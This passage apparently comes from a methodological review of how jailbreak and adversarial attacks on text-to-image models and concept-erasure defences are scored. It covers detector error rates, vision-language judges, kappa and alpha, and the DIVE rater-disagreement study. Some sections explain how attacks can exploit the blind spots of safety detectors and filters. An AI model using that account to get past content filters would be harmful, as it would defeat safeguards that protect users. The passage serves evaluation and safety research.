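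In the UDA test in *VisualErase*, for example, NudeNet flagged 30.5% of the 118 cases. Correcting for the error rates from Liu and colleagues' generated images would raise that to 53%, or about 63 cases. The stricter recognisability rule flagged none. The correction moves the estimate further from the stricter result because it treats NudeNet's errors as mostly missed nudity, when on these images they were apparently mostly false alarms.

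The attack seems to have changed NudeNet's error rate. On ordinary prompts for nudity, NudeNet flagged 2 of 118 images from the same erased model. A case counts as a success in the UDA figure if either the ordinary image or an attack image is positive, so at least 34 of the 36 cases apparently depend on images from the attack. If the rule is right about those cases, NudeNet's false alarms were rare before the attack and common after it, so no single error rate for that model could correct both results.

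This is the most serious limitation of the correction, because attacks can select for a detector's mistakes. An attack that retries until the detector reports success will stop at a false positive just as it would at a true one. If the same detector also serves as the system's image filter, its true positive rate on the images that reach the user falls towards zero, because the filter has already removed the harmful images it can detect.

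Even when the correction uses the right error rates, a poor detector gives imprecise results. The correction divides by TPR − FPR, which is small for a poor detector, so it magnifies random variation. If a detector flags 50% of harmful images and 40% of harmless ones, an uncertainty of 2 percentage points in the flagged rate becomes 20 points in the true rate. Uncertainty about the error rates adds to this.

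Researchers can avoid relying on error rates measured elsewhere by having people label random samples of both the flagged and unflagged images from their own experiment. Suppose a detector flags 300 of 1,000 images, and people find that 60% of the sampled flagged images and 10% of the sampled unflagged ones are harmful. The estimated true rate is 0.3 × 60% + 0.7 × 10% = 25%. Each combination of attack and defence needs its own samples, since the UDA test suggests that the detector's errors can differ between combinations.

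### Whether one fixed detector is enough for a comparison

Despite these problems, researchers have a reasonable case for using NudeNet to compare results. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that success rates depend on the detector and threshold, but argue that keeping both fixed allows a controlled comparison between methods. Farashah and colleagues found that NudeNet raised false alarms, but kept it for their main results so that readers could compare those results with earlier work.

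The argument holds if the detector has the same error rates on every method's images. The flagged rate then rises linearly with the true rate, so the methods keep their order even though the rates are wrong. But if one method's failures look like blur and another's look like partly clothed people, the detector's error rates may differ between the two methods, and the order can change.

*VisualErase* scored the same methods with NudeNet at a threshold of 0.45 and with its own recognisability rule, so the two sets of results can be compared directly. The table gives success rates for UDA, which attacks through prompts, and TINA+, which attacks without using text.

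| Erasure method | UDA, NudeNet | UDA, rule | TINA+, NudeNet | TINA+, rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMN | 97.9% | 38.7% | 100.0% | 44.9% |
| MACE | 81.7% | 7.7% | 93.2% | 43.2% |
| UCE | 78.9% | 7.7% | 97.5% | 41.5% |
| ESD | 76.1% | 5.6% | 86.4% | 39.0% |
| RECE | 63.4% | 2.1% | 93.2% | 41.5% |
| VisualErase | 30.5% | 0.0% | 19.5% | 0.0% |
| STEREO | 25.4% | 0.0% | 97.5% | 47.5% |
| AdvUnlearn | 23.2% | 0.7% | 92.4% | 44.9% |
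| SalUn | 13.4% | 0.0% | 73.7% | 47.5% |

The UDA results mostly support the reply. Both evaluators rank the five weakest methods in the same order, apart from a tie. But NudeNet's scores make these methods look worse than they are. MACE looks almost as vulnerable as FMN by NudeNet, while the rule finds recognisable nudity five times as often for FMN as for MACE. The researchers' own method also moves from fourth place to a tie for first.

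TINA+ is a harder case for the reply. By NudeNet's count, SalUn is clearly the best of the earlier methods, with 87 successful attacks in 118 cases, compared with 115 for STEREO. By the rule, both have 56, the most of any method. The rule's results for the eight earlier methods are close together, with only ten cases between ESD and SalUn, so they don't establish that SalUn is the worst. But SalUn's large advantage under NudeNet disappears under the rule, whereas the new method leads under both evaluators.

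The researchers who designed the recognisability rule also developed the method that benefits most from it under UDA. They fixed the rule's cut-offs in advance and also published the unfavourable NudeNet results, which makes their evidence stronger than the rule alone would. Still, neither column is ground truth, and the disagreement shows only that at least one evaluator treats the methods unequally.

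Using the same detector also doesn't guarantee that methods are tested on the same number of cases. VisualErase's 30.5% under UDA is 36 of 118 cases, but the rates for most of the other methods fit 142 cases and not 118. MACE's 81.7%, for instance, is 116 of 142. If VisualErase had been tested on the same 142 cases and still had 36 flagged images, its rate would be 25.4%, equal to STEREO's.

A fixed detector is therefore good enough to separate a method that fails on nearly every prompt from one that rarely fails. For closer comparisons, researchers could score every image with two detectors that work differently, then have people label a sample of each method's images on which the detectors disagree. If the disagreements are mostly false alarms for one method and mostly misses for another, neither detector's ranking is reliable. People would still need to label a smaller sample of the images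 on which the detectors agree, because both detectors can make the same mistake.

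## Vision-language models as judges of attack success

Many recent papers use a vision-language model to decide whether an attack succeeded. Researchers can write a definition for a single study and switch from nudity to company logos by changing a paragraph of instructions, whereas detectors such as NudeNet and Q16 apply a standard their developers fixed in training. However, the model's verdicts depend on how the instructions are worded, and the success rate can be heavily biased even when the model's rate of agreement with people is high.

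### The instructions and the answer

A judge receives the image, a written definition of harm and sometimes the target prompt. The instructions also specify the answer format, because a program has to process thousands of answers. Kil and colleagues wrote separate instructions for eight kinds of harm and used an open model, Qwen3-VL-8B, to assign one of four labels. For nudity, "not relevant" means the picture contains no person, and "safe" means everyone in it is fully covered. "Partial" means some exposure, such as underwear or a swimsuit, and "full" means clear and explicit nudity.

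Small changes in wording can change many verdicts. These instructions classify a topless person wearing bottoms as "partial" but fully exposed breasts as "full", and require the milder label when in doubt. The judge may therefore label a picture that NudeNet flags for exposed breasts as "partial".

A judge needs to see the target prompt if an attack counts as successful only when the attacker gets what they asked for. In *Reading Between the Pixels*, Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that put harmful writing into otherwise ordinary pictures. GPT-4o first transcribed the writing, then compared the transcript with the target prompt and decided whether the text was harmful and relevant. A judge that knows the prompt could read too much into half-legible text, so it makes sense to provide the prompt only after the transcription.

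### Telling the judge why a prompt is risky

In T2I-RiskyPrompt, Zhang and colleagues give their judge a narrower task. The judge receives the image and the list of risky elements recorded for that prompt, then outputs yes or no depending on whether the image matches anything on the list. The table compares this method with two simpler detectors and with the same model (Qwen2.5-VL-3B) given only a definition of the risk category.

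| Risky images | NSFW classifier | Q16 | Judge with definition | Judge with annotated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit pornography | 97.8% | 10.5% | 97.4% | 95.2% |
| Bloody content | 2.2% | 88.5% | 91.9% | 91.6% |
| Company logos | 0.3% | 0.2% | 63.6% | 95.2% |
| Illegal trade | 22.7% | 21.4% | 2.4% | 86.0% |
| Average of 14 subcategories | 17.1% | 47.9% | 71.0% | 91.8% |

The reasons helped most in categories where a general definition is hard to apply to a picture. An illegal sale may look like any other sale unless the judge is told which goods to look for. Illegal trade and "other illegal content" accounted for more than half of the average improvement, while accuracy on pornography and blood fell slightly.

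These figures are true positive rates, although Zhang and colleagues call them accuracies, so a judge that always answered yes would score 100%. If the logo images had included many harmless ones, the NSFW classifier would have been right about most of those, and its accuracy would have been far above 0.3%.

False positives are possible because one matching element is enough for a yes. If the list for a drug deal includes banknotes and bags of white powder, a picture of someone paying cash for groceries would match. Testing the judge on harmless images generated from the same prompts, for example by a model with concept erasure, would measure how often this happens.

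The list also makes the verdict depend on what the prompt requested. If a prompt asks for a bloody fight and the model draws an unrelated nude, the judge should answer no. The method requires people to annotate every prompt. When Zhang and colleagues compared their prompts with five other collections, they used Q16 and the NSFW classifier, presumably because the other collections had no annotated reasons.

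### Safety and relevance in one score

Kil and colleagues wanted to prevent concept-erasure methods from scoring better by producing noise. They define the safety rate as the share of all images that the judge labels "safe" or "partial", so an irrelevant image lowers the rate as much as a full violation does.

The judge does not see the prompt, so relevance here means relevance to the kind of harm. If a user asks for a nude in a painter's studio and gets a clothed man on a bus, the judge labels the image "safe". Images labelled "not relevant" are not always noise. In one additional experiment, Kil and colleagues looked at every image with that label and found recognisable pictures that no longer matched the request.

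They also rescored the same images with NudeNet at a threshold of 0.8. These are some of the results on 151 prompts from the P4D attack for their own method, EBSG, and two earlier ones, SAFREE and SGF.

| Method | Safety rate | Full violations | Not relevant | Flagged by NudeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EBSG | 97.4% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 9.3% |
| SAFREE | 70.9% | 21.2% | 7.9% | 29.1% |
| SAFREE with SGF | 70.2% | 25.8% | 4.0% | 6.0% |
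| RECE | 70.2% | 1.3% | 28.5% | 13.9% |
| ESD | 64.9% | 31.1% | 4.0% | 69.5% |

RECE has the same safety rate as SAFREE with SGF, but the judge classified 2 images from RECE as fully explicit and 39 from SAFREE with SGF. Readers therefore need the share of full violations to determine an attack success rate.

Which method does best also depends on whether NudeNet or the judge scores the images. SAFREE with SGF has the lowest NudeNet rate on all four nudity collections, while EBSG has the highest safety rate from the judge on all four. Noise can't explain this difference on the P4D prompts, because the judge labeled only 6 of the 151 images from SAFREE with SGF irrelevant. It labeled 39 fully nude, but NudeNet flagged only 9 images in total, so at least 30 of those 39 went unflagged. For ESD, by contrast, NudeNet flagged more than twice as many images as the judge labeled full violations,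 perhaps because many showed partial nudity.

For six other kinds of harm, Kil and colleagues used Q16 as the second evaluator. The same method scored best by both Q16 and the judge for shocking content, harassment and hate, but not for violence, self-harm or illegal activity. On self-harm, the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion scored best by Q16, which flagged 8 of its 60 images, and worst by the judge, which put only 3 of the 60 in its two safe groups. The safety rate doesn't show how many of the other 57 were violations and how many were irrelevant pictures. Kil and colleagues acknowledge that a change in ranking does not show which evaluator is right.

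### Checking the judge against people

To test the judge, Kil and colleagues had 20 volunteers label 400 images with the same four labels. They kept the 328 images that had at least three votes and compared the majority label with the judge's. The two matched on 62% of the images, or 83% if "safe" and "partial" count as one label. The published precision and recall figures are enough to reconstruct the full comparison:

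| Majority of people | Judge: safe or partial | Judge: full | Judge: not relevant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe or partial | 160 | 51 | 0 | 211 |
| Full | 2 | 32 | 0 | 34 |
| Not relevant | 2 | 2 | 79 | 83 |
| Total | 164 | 85 | 79 | 328 |

The judge correctly labeled 32 of the 34 full violations, but it also gave that label to 53 of the 294 other images, a false positive rate of 18%. If these images came from an attack, the success rate would be 26% by the judge's labels and 10% by human labels. Kil and colleagues call their judge conservative, which is fair for a safety rate because its mistakes make safeguards look worse than they are, but in a paper about an attack the same mistakes would exaggerate the attack's success.

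These error rates vary by type of harm. With "safe" and "partial" merged, the judge matched the majority on 93% of the sexual images but only 70% of the harassment images. Each figure is based on about 40 images.

In a separate test, the judge had to pick the safer image in each of 672 pairs. It was right 95% of the time when it made a choice, but only 42% of the time if ties count as errors, because it called more than half of the pairs a tie. A judge can thus be good at comparing two clearly different images without being reliable at deciding whether a single image is unsafe.

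### Cohen's kappa

Simple agreement can be high by chance. If 90% of the images are harmful, a judge that calls everything harmful will agree with people 90% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected if the judge and the human labellers each labelled at random but kept their own overall shares of harmful and harmless labels. If the judge labels a share *j* of the images harmful and people label a share *h* harmful, then *p*ₑ = *jh* + (1 − *j*)(1 − *h*). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

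Ying and colleagues compared GPT-4o with the majority vote of three volunteers and reported 92.5% agreement and a kappa of 0.85. The second column below shows an invented sample of 400 images that would produce both figures. The third column shows a sample with the same number of disagreements, but in which GPT-4o and the volunteer majority each label 90% of the images harmful.

| | Half harmful | 90% harmful |
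|---|---|---|
| Both say harmful | 185 | 345 |
| Only the judge says harmful | 15 | 15 |
| Only people say harmful | 15 | 15 |
| Both say harmless | 185 | 25 |
| Observed agreement | 92.5% | 92.5% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 50% | 82% |
| Kappa | 0.85 | 0.58 |

The judge's false positive rate is 7.5% in the balanced sample (15 of 200) and 37.5% in the unbalanced one (15 of 40). Kappa reflects this difference, but the agreement rate does not. The agreement rate and kappa that Ying and colleagues report imply that their sample was close to evenly split.

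Kappa is still hard to compare between papers, because it depends on the mix of images as well as on the judge. A judge that makes 7.5% errors on both harmful and harmless images has a kappa of 0.85 on a balanced sample and 0.67 on one where 90% of the images are harmful. When the question is only whether an image is a full violation, the counts from Kil and colleagues give 83% agreement but a kappa of only 0.46. The four counts behind a kappa are more useful than the kappa, since readers can use them to calculate the error rates and correct the success rate.

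### Small samples and the people who label them

If a judge agrees with people on 93 of 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate is about 86% to 97%, which corresponds to a kappa between about 0.73 and 0.93 if the sample is balanced. Ying and colleagues report 92.5% agreement but don't give the size of their sample. It could have been 40 images, with 37 agreements and an interval of 80% to 97%, or 200 images, with 185 agreements and an interval of 88% to 95%. It can't have been 100, since 92.5% of 100 is not a whole number.

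An unbalanced sample is even less informative about the rarer kind of image. If only 10 of 100 images are harmless, a judge with a false positive rate of 25% has a 6% chance of making no mistakes on them. Researchers can avoid this by having people label equal numbers of images that the judge called harmful and harmless, then weighting the results as in the previous section.

Ying and colleagues chose a random subset, and their three volunteers had no part in designing the attack. The volunteers saw the malicious requests because they needed them to judge relevance. The requests may also have made ambiguous text seem more harmful to both the volunteers and GPT-4o, and this shared bias would raise agreement between them. Half of the volunteers could label harm before seeing the request, which would show how much the request affects the labels. Annotators should also not know which method produced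 an image, what result the researchers hope for or what the judge decided.

The volunteers in the study by Kil and colleagues read a shortened version of the judge's instructions. Comparing their answers with the judge's therefore tests whether the judge applies the definition in those instructions as people do, but not whether people would have chosen that definition themselves.

Agreement among annotators differs from agreement between annotators and the judge. If two people label 100 images and reach a kappa of 0.82, the task is clear enough for them to label similarly, but the judge could still disagree with both. A judge can also match the majority more often than individuals match each other. If three people each make independent errors on 10% of the images, any two of them agree 82% of the time, while their majority is wrong on only 2.8%. Ying and colleagues report only the judge's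 agreement with the majority, so readers can't tell how divided the volunteers were.

### Refusals, new versions and related models

A judge with safety training may refuse to assess some images. GPT-4o refused to rewrite pornographic prompts for Zhang and colleagues, who had to train another model for that part of their benchmark. If a judge also refuses to assess explicit images, the missing verdicts will be concentrated among the attack's clearest successes.

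Suppose 40 of 100 images are harmful, and the judge refuses to assess the 10 most explicit ones but labels the other 90 images correctly. The success rate is 30% if refusals count as harmless, 33% if the researchers drop those images and 40% if refusals count as harmful. A program that searches the judge's answer for the word "yes" will count refusals as harmless, even if nobody decided that it should. Researchers should report the number of refusals and have people label those images.

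Changing the judge can also change the reported success rate. With annotated reasons, the 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL recognised 91.8% of the risky images in Zhang and colleagues' test, the 7-billion version 76.5% and the 32-billion version 89.5%. If 80% of an attack's images were risky, replacing the smallest judge with the middle one would lower the reported rate from about 73% to 61%, ignoring false positives. The smallest model may label images as risky more readily, which would raise its score on a test of risky images.

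A paper that uses a hosted judge should give the judge's exact version and the dates of use, just as it should for a hosted image generator. Rerunning the judge on a fixed set of human-labelled images whenever it changes would show whether it now scores the same images differently.

A judge may also come from the same developer as the system under test. Ying and colleagues used GPT-4o to judge seven image generators, including two from OpenAI. Those two had the lowest success rates for the main attack on both sets of requests. OpenAI's safeguards may have been better, or GPT-4o may fail to flag the same images that their safeguards miss. The overall agreement rate can't show which explanation is right, but separate human checks for each generator could.

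Success rates can also be inflated when the same model guides the attack and judges it. *Dynamic Defense Profiling Enables Cognitive Jailbreak of Text-to-Image Models* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to help guide the attack, and NudeNet or Q16 to decide whether it succeeded. The two roles aren't fully separate, because the score that guides the attack also includes the output of an NSFW classifier, and the paper gives NudeNet as an example. Ying and colleagues normally used different models for feedback and judging. When GPT-4o, their judge, also provided the feedback, the success rate barely changed, so the overlap probably didn't inflate that result much.

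## How 637 people judged harm in the DIVE study

When researchers check a judge against people in an attack paper, they usually ask a few annotators to apply the researchers' own definition of harm. For *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) instead asked 637 people for their own opinions of 1,000 images and the prompts used to generate them. They named the resulting dataset DIVE (Diverse Intersectional Visual Evaluation).

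The raters often disagreed. Their reliability score was 0.24, on a scale where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Much of the disagreement comes from how Rastogi and colleagues chose the images, so the low score alone doesn't show that a success rate based on counting harmful images is uninformative.

### The public challenge that supplied the images

The images come from a public challenge that Quaye, Parrish and colleagues (2024) describe in *Adversarial Nibbler*. Participants looked for prompts that seem harmless but lead a model to produce a harmful image. For each prompt, a website showed them up to 12 images from DALL·E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, in random order and without naming the models. Participants picked a harmful image and recorded the kind of harm it showed, the group it targeted and the strategy they had used. They also rewrote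 the prompt to describe what the image showed.

The challenge covered sexually explicit images, violent or graphic images, stereotypes and bias, and hate symbols or harassment. Quaye and colleagues kept these categories broad so that participants could use their own judgement. In the first round, from July to October 2023, 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 submitted something. Website statistics suggest that more than half of the participants were in North America and almost none were in Africa, so the images reflect what a fairly small group thought to look for.

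Fourteen professional raters trained in safety policy then checked the submissions, with five of them judging each prompt-image pair. One in ten of their items had a known answer, so Quaye and colleagues could measure their accuracy. These raters were right about 92% of the test images but only 82% of the test prompts.

### Choosing pairs that divided the policy raters

Rastogi and colleagues used the policy raters' votes to find images that people disagree about. For each pair, they added a sixth vote of "unsafe" for the participant who had submitted it. Within each combination of harm and topic, they took the most evenly split pairs first. When they ran out of split pairs, they preferred pairs that most of the policy raters had called safe over those that nearly everyone had called unsafe.

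| Policy raters who voted "unsafe" | Original collection | DIVE |
|---|---|---|
| None of 5 | 1,768 (34%) | 366 (37%) |
| 1 | 447 (9%) | 228 (23%) |
| 2 | 219 (4%) | 165 (17%) |
| 3 | 196 (4%) | 134 (13%) |
| 4 | 281 (5%) | 52 (5%) |
| All 5 | 2,308 (44%) | 55 (6%) |

This selection removed most of the clearly harmful images. All five policy raters had voted "unsafe" on 44% of the original pairs but on only 6% of those in DIVE. An earlier report on the same ratings, *Insights on Disagreement Patterns in Multimodal Safety Perception across Diverse Rater Groups* (Rastogi, Teh and colleagues, 2024), states that all the policy raters called 36.6% of the DIVE pairs unsafe, but its own table shows that none of them called those 366 pairs unsafe.

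The final set has 450 pairs for bias (including hate), 300 for sexual content and 250 for violence, so it contains far more stereotypes than most collections of attack prompts.

### Who the raters were and what they answered

Rastogi and colleagues recruited the raters through Prolific, a website for paid studies. They recruited 23 to 25 people for each of 30 groups, defined by gender (men and women), age (18–27, 28–43, and 44 or over) and ethnicity (Black, White, Latinx, South Asian and East Asian). The "East Asian" group also included people of Middle Eastern background, and the "South Asian" group included Southeast Asians. All the raters spoke fluent English, had at least some college education and lived in the United States or the United Kingdom. The study therefore compares groups within two rich countries and can't show how people in Nigeria or India would rate the same images.

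Each rater saw about 50 pairs, and each pair received 32 ratings on average, from at least 20 of the 30 groups. Raters scored how harmful they found each pair themselves and how harmful they thought other people would find it, both on a five-point scale from "not at all harmful" (0) to "completely harmful" (4). They could also answer "unsure", name the type of harm and add a comment.

### Krippendorff's alpha and the score of 0.24

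Cohen's kappa compares two sets of labels. Krippendorff's alpha does a similar job for any number of raters, even if each of them rates only some of the images. It can also count a disagreement between 0 and 4 as worse than one between 0 and 1. Rastogi and colleagues cite Krippendorff's work for their reliability score, so it is presumably this measure:

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ

Here *D*ₒ is the average disagreement between two ratings of the same image, and *D*ₑ is the average disagreement between two ratings picked at random from the whole dataset. A common way to measure the disagreement between two ratings is to square the difference. In this invented example, two people rate two sets of four images:

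| | Clear-cut images | Borderline images |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of image 1 | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 |
| Ratings of image 2 | 0 and 1 | 1 and 2 |
| Ratings of image 3 | 3 and 4 | 2 and 1 |
| Ratings of image 4 | 4 and 4 | 2 and 2 |
| Observed disagreement, *D*ₒ | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Expected disagreement, *D*ₑ | 7.43 | 0.57 |
| Alpha | 0.93 | 0.13 |

In both sets, the raters agree exactly on two images and differ by one point on the other two. Alpha is high for the clear-cut set because its images differ by much more than one point, and low for the borderline set because its images hardly differ. An alpha of 0.24 means two ratings of the same pair disagreed 76% as much as two ratings picked at random.

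Agreement among the policy raters depended heavily on which images they judged. With "unsure" counted as not unsafe, the vote counts above give an alpha of 0.79 for the original collection and 0.29 for the DIVE pairs, though the raters and their rules were the same. The 0.29 is probably a little too low, because Rastogi and colleagues used those votes to choose the pairs, and some of the splits must have been chance disagreements that would not recur in a second vote. Yes-or-no votes are also not strictly comparable with five-point ratings. Still, a group of trained professionals would have looked almost as unreliable as the public on these images.

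Alpha describes single ratings, and averages are more reliable. If the raters' errors are independent, the reliability of an average of *n* ratings is roughly

*n*α / (1 + (*n* − 1)α)

With an alpha of 0.24, this gives a reliability of 0.49 for three raters, 0.61 for five and 0.91 for 32. The average DIVE rating of an image is therefore fairly stable, but two panels of three people judging similar images could easily reach different verdicts.

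### Small differences between groups

Women tended to give higher scores than men, and Black raters higher scores than White raters. Rastogi and colleagues compared women and men of the same age group and ethnicity on images about the same topic, and found that a woman's rating of harm to herself exceeded a man's with probability 0.55. A Black rater's rating exceeded a White rater's with probability 0.57. This statistic usually counts a tie as half, so 0.5 means no difference, and 0.55 means the woman gave the higher score 10 percentage points more often than the man did. The average score was 1.08 for women and 0.85 for men. It was 1.20 for Black raters and 0.77 for White raters.

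The differences were smaller for harm to others, with probabilities of 0.52 for gender and 0.53 for Black and White raters. Age made almost no difference overall, with a probability of 0.503 that one of the youngest raters gave a higher score than one of the oldest. All these results are statistically significant, but with about 32,000 ratings, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant.

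A rater's group is a weak predictor of how they will rate a given image. Among groups defined by age and ethnicity, Black raters aged 18 to 27 agreed with one another most, with a reliability of 0.33 among themselves and 0.24 with everyone else. Even within that group, two ratings of the same prompt-image pair disagreed about two thirds as much as two ratings picked at random.

Small differences can still change some verdicts. Rastogi and colleagues repeatedly drew five ratings from one group and five from all the other raters, then compared each set's average score with a threshold for "unsafe". Of the 450 bias pairs, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the other raters would probably have called safe. In each category of harm, women flagged 9 to 14 pairs that men would probably have called safe. These pairs are a small part of the dataset, but a panel without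 such raters would consistently miss them.

Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *Just a strange pic*, removed the 350 sexual and gender-related pairs to test whether women gave higher scores because many of the sexual images show women. The difference between men's and women's scores barely changed. Removing the pairs about race and nationality also barely changed the gap between White and non-White raters.

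### Three evaluators on the same pairs

Rastogi and colleagues also ran two safety classifiers, LlavaGuard and ShieldGemma, on the 1,000 pairs and compared them with the majority vote of the policy raters. The policy raters labelled 24% of the pairs unsafe, ShieldGemma 25% and LlavaGuard 34%, but only 88 pairs (9% of the total) were labelled unsafe by all three.

| Content | All three say safe | All three say unsafe | They disagree |
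|---|---|---|---|
| Bias (450 pairs) | 307 (68%) | 16 (4%) | 127 (28%) |
| Sexual (300 pairs) | 115 (38%) | 51 (17%) | 134 (45%) |
| Violent (250 pairs) | 87 (35%) | 21 (8%) | 142 (57%) |
| All (1,000 pairs) | 509 (51%) | 88 (9%) | 403 (40%) |

If the evaluators had labelled the pairs independently at these rates, all three would have flagged about 2%, so they agreed more often than chance would predict. But the two classifiers together confirmed only a little more than a third of the policy raters' unsafe verdicts. The alpha for the three evaluators is about 0.33, not much higher than the public's.

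The totals imply that about 240 pairs were flagged by exactly one evaluator and about 160 by exactly two. If an attack had produced these images, its success rate would be 49% when at least one evaluator had to flag an image, 25% when at least two did and 9% when all three did. The policy raters' 24% also depends on which pairs were selected, since their majority had called 53% of the original collection unsafe.

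The evaluators agreed most often on bias (68%, first row), nearly always by calling a pair safe. Many of the 637 raters disagreed. To compare them with the evaluators, Rastogi and colleagues took the higher of each rater's two harm scores, then the most common of these scores for each pair. By this measure, the policy raters and both classifiers missed a large share of the harmful bias pairs and fewer of the sexual ones. The policy raters and LlavaGuard also did better on violence than on bias, but ShieldGemma did not.

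Taking the higher score makes the public look stricter. A rater who personally saw nothing wrong with a stereotype, but thought others might object, counts as having found it harmful. The most common score isn't always a majority view, since on average only about 15 of the 32 raters gave it. These choices probably exaggerate how much the evaluators missed, but they don't explain why the misses were more common for bias.

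However, Rastogi and colleagues found in the 2024 report that the public often gave a score of 0 to violent images that the policy raters had called unsafe. Replacing trained raters with a diverse public would therefore make an evaluation stricter about stereotypes and possibly more lenient about violence.

### What a score of 2 means

A five-point scale is useful only if people use the numbers in a similar way. Mishra, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) tested this with the DIVE ratings in *Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters*. For each score from 0 to 4, they calculated the share of images given that score that the policy raters had called unsafe. If a group used the scale as the policy raters would expect, this share should rise with every step.

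The study's summary measure runs from 0 to 1, and reaches 1 when all the images in the upper part of the scale are unsafe and none in the lower part are. Across the five ethnic groups, it ranged from 0.34 to 0.45 for sexual images, 0.25 to 0.31 for violent images, and 0.18 to 0.21 for biased images. So a higher score on the scale was a better sign of a policy violation for sexual images than for biased ones.

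Mishra and colleagues say the figures for bias are low because bias is harder to judge objectively. The policy may also contribute, because a rater who notices a stereotype that the policy allows will score badly on this measure. The measure also tends to be low when the policy raters call few images unsafe, as they did for bias.

The group that seems to use the scale worst depends on the standard of comparison. Latinx and East Asian raters had the lowest results when the standard was the policy raters, and Black raters had the lowest when it was the rest of the public. A researcher who kept only the raters with the best results would therefore exclude different people depending on the standard. Mishra and colleagues warn against using their measures to exclude groups.

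A single image can receive every score on the scale. The DIVE study lists 35 ratings for a picture of an injured toe: one 0, four 1s, fourteen 2s, ten 3s and six 4s. If a score of at least 2 counts as harmful, 86% of the raters found the picture harmful. With a threshold of 3, 46% did, so the majority verdict changes. A paper that turns such ratings into a yes or no should report the threshold and, ideally, the results with the threshold one point higher and one point lower.

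### Reasons the raters gave

The raters left 5,372 comments, on about 17% of their ratings. Wang and colleagues searched the comments for reasons that the multiple-choice answers had missed. A third of the raters wrote no comments, while 90 people wrote more than 20 each, so those 90 must have written over a third of the total. The comments are therefore good evidence of the kinds of reasons people have, but they don't reliably show how common each reason is.

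Many comments describe a feeling instead of a type of harm. Raters mentioned fear 233 times, more than any other emotion. Nearly half of these mentions were about violent images. The next largest group was about images that the raters did not consider harmful, which suggests that an image can frighten someone who would not want a filter to block it.

Technical faults affected the ratings too. Image generators of that period often produced distorted faces and misplaced limbs, which some raters found disturbing. One rater took a distorted face as a sign of pain, while another dismissed a similar fault as harmless. Concept erasure can also leave blurred or malformed bodies, so annotators who call such pictures harmful when testing it may be reacting to the distortion rather than to any remaining nudity.

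Raters also judged the prompt, although the instructions told them to concentrate on the image. One wrote, "The image isn't harmful but the prompt definitely is". Some excused an image because the prompt gave an innocent explanation for what it showed, while others objected that a viewer without that explanation would take it for something worse. Both views are reasonable, because an image may be seen first by the person who typed the prompt and later by people online who never read it.

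The raters always saw the prompt before the image, so the DIVE scores can't show how much of the harm came from each, as Rastogi and colleagues acknowledge. Showing some raters only the image, others only the prompt, and the rest both would answer the question.

Asking raters about other people's reactions added more variation because they had to imagine who those people were. Every group scored harm to others higher on average than harm to themselves, by 0.34 points among White raters and 0.14 among Black raters. For one pair whose prompt involved a racial slur, every Black rater called the image safe and every other rater called it unsafe, so a majority vote would have hidden the opinion of the people the slur targets.

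### Whether the disagreement undermines attack success rates

The disagreement about harm reflected in DIVE's score of 0.24 is not a reason to dismiss human checks of explicit nudity in attack papers. DIVE left out most of the images that all the policy raters had called unsafe, and it selected its 300 sexual pairs in the same way as the rest. The plainly pornographic pictures that some attacks produce are therefore the kind of image that DIVE contains least of.

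DIVE also asked people how harmful an image was, while annotators in attack papers usually decide whether it meets a definition, such as whether it shows exposed genitals. Two people can agree that an image meets the definition and still disagree about how harmful it is. The DIVE prompts were also meant to look innocent, whereas a typical target prompt in an attack paper openly requests the prohibited content.

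The sceptic has a better case when an attack's results resemble the DIVE images. Attacks on models with concept erasure often produce partly clothed or ambiguous figures, and detectors make many of their errors on such images. Some papers also count broad categories like hate or shocking content without defining them precisely. In both cases, three annotators may be too few, and high agreement on a sample of obvious cases is weak evidence of agreement on ambiguous ones. Researchers could test whether three are enough by having a larger panel rate a random sample of their own images, not only the disputed ones, and reporting alpha separately for each category of harm.

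### A small model asked to imitate the raters

Collecting 32 opinions on every image is expensive, so Rastogi and colleagues tested whether a language model could predict them. They gave the images and prompts to a small, 4-billion-parameter version of Gemma, Google's family of open models. They then used Kendall's tau to measure how well its scores matched those of each of the 30 groups. Tau is 1 if the model and the human raters put every pair of images in the same order, 0 if there is no relationship between their orderings, and −1 if the order is always reversed.

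The average correlation was 0.02 when the instructions did not mention demographics. It rose to 0.23 when they told the model to take the perspective of, for example, a woman of a certain age and ethnicity. Adding examples of ratings made no further difference.

The whole improvement may come from a clearer scoring scale rather than from the model knowing how different groups see harm. Both versions of the instructions asked for a harmfulness score between 0 and 4, but only the version with demographics explained that 0 meant safe and 4 meant very unsafe. The correlations also rose by similar amounts for all the groups, to between 0.22 and 0.25, as one would expect if the model had understood the scale better. Running the version without demographics again, with the scale explained, would separate the two effects.

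The low correlation is also weak evidence about what stronger models can do. Rastogi and colleagues tested only one small model, without training it on the ratings, and they note that larger ones may do better. Each of the 30 groups supplied only about one rating per image, and individual ratings are noisy. If the reliability of a single rating is 0.24, even a model that predicted the average opinion perfectly would have an ordinary correlation of only about 0.49 with individual ratings. A fairer test would compare a model's predictions with the average of many raters, then check separately whether it predicts the differences between groups.

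### Disagreement as noise or as information

Researchers who build benchmarks often treat disagreement as a fault in the instructions. If annotators disagree about whether a swimsuit counts as nudity, the researchers add a sentence about swimsuits to resolve it. This makes sense partly because two attacks can be compared fairly only if the same standard applies to both. A successful attack is also supposed to produce an image that the safeguards should have stopped, which depends on the service's rules and not on how many people dislike the image. The policy raters' alpha of 0.79 on the original collection suggests that written rules and training can produce consistent verdicts on most images.

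Rastogi et al. and Wang et al. argue that this consistency can hide a mistake. If a policy omits a kind of stereotype, everyone who follows the policy will miss it too, and their high agreement will make the result look reliable. Wang et al. propose keeping policy ratings and reporting the comments and disagreements of a wider public as an additional signal.

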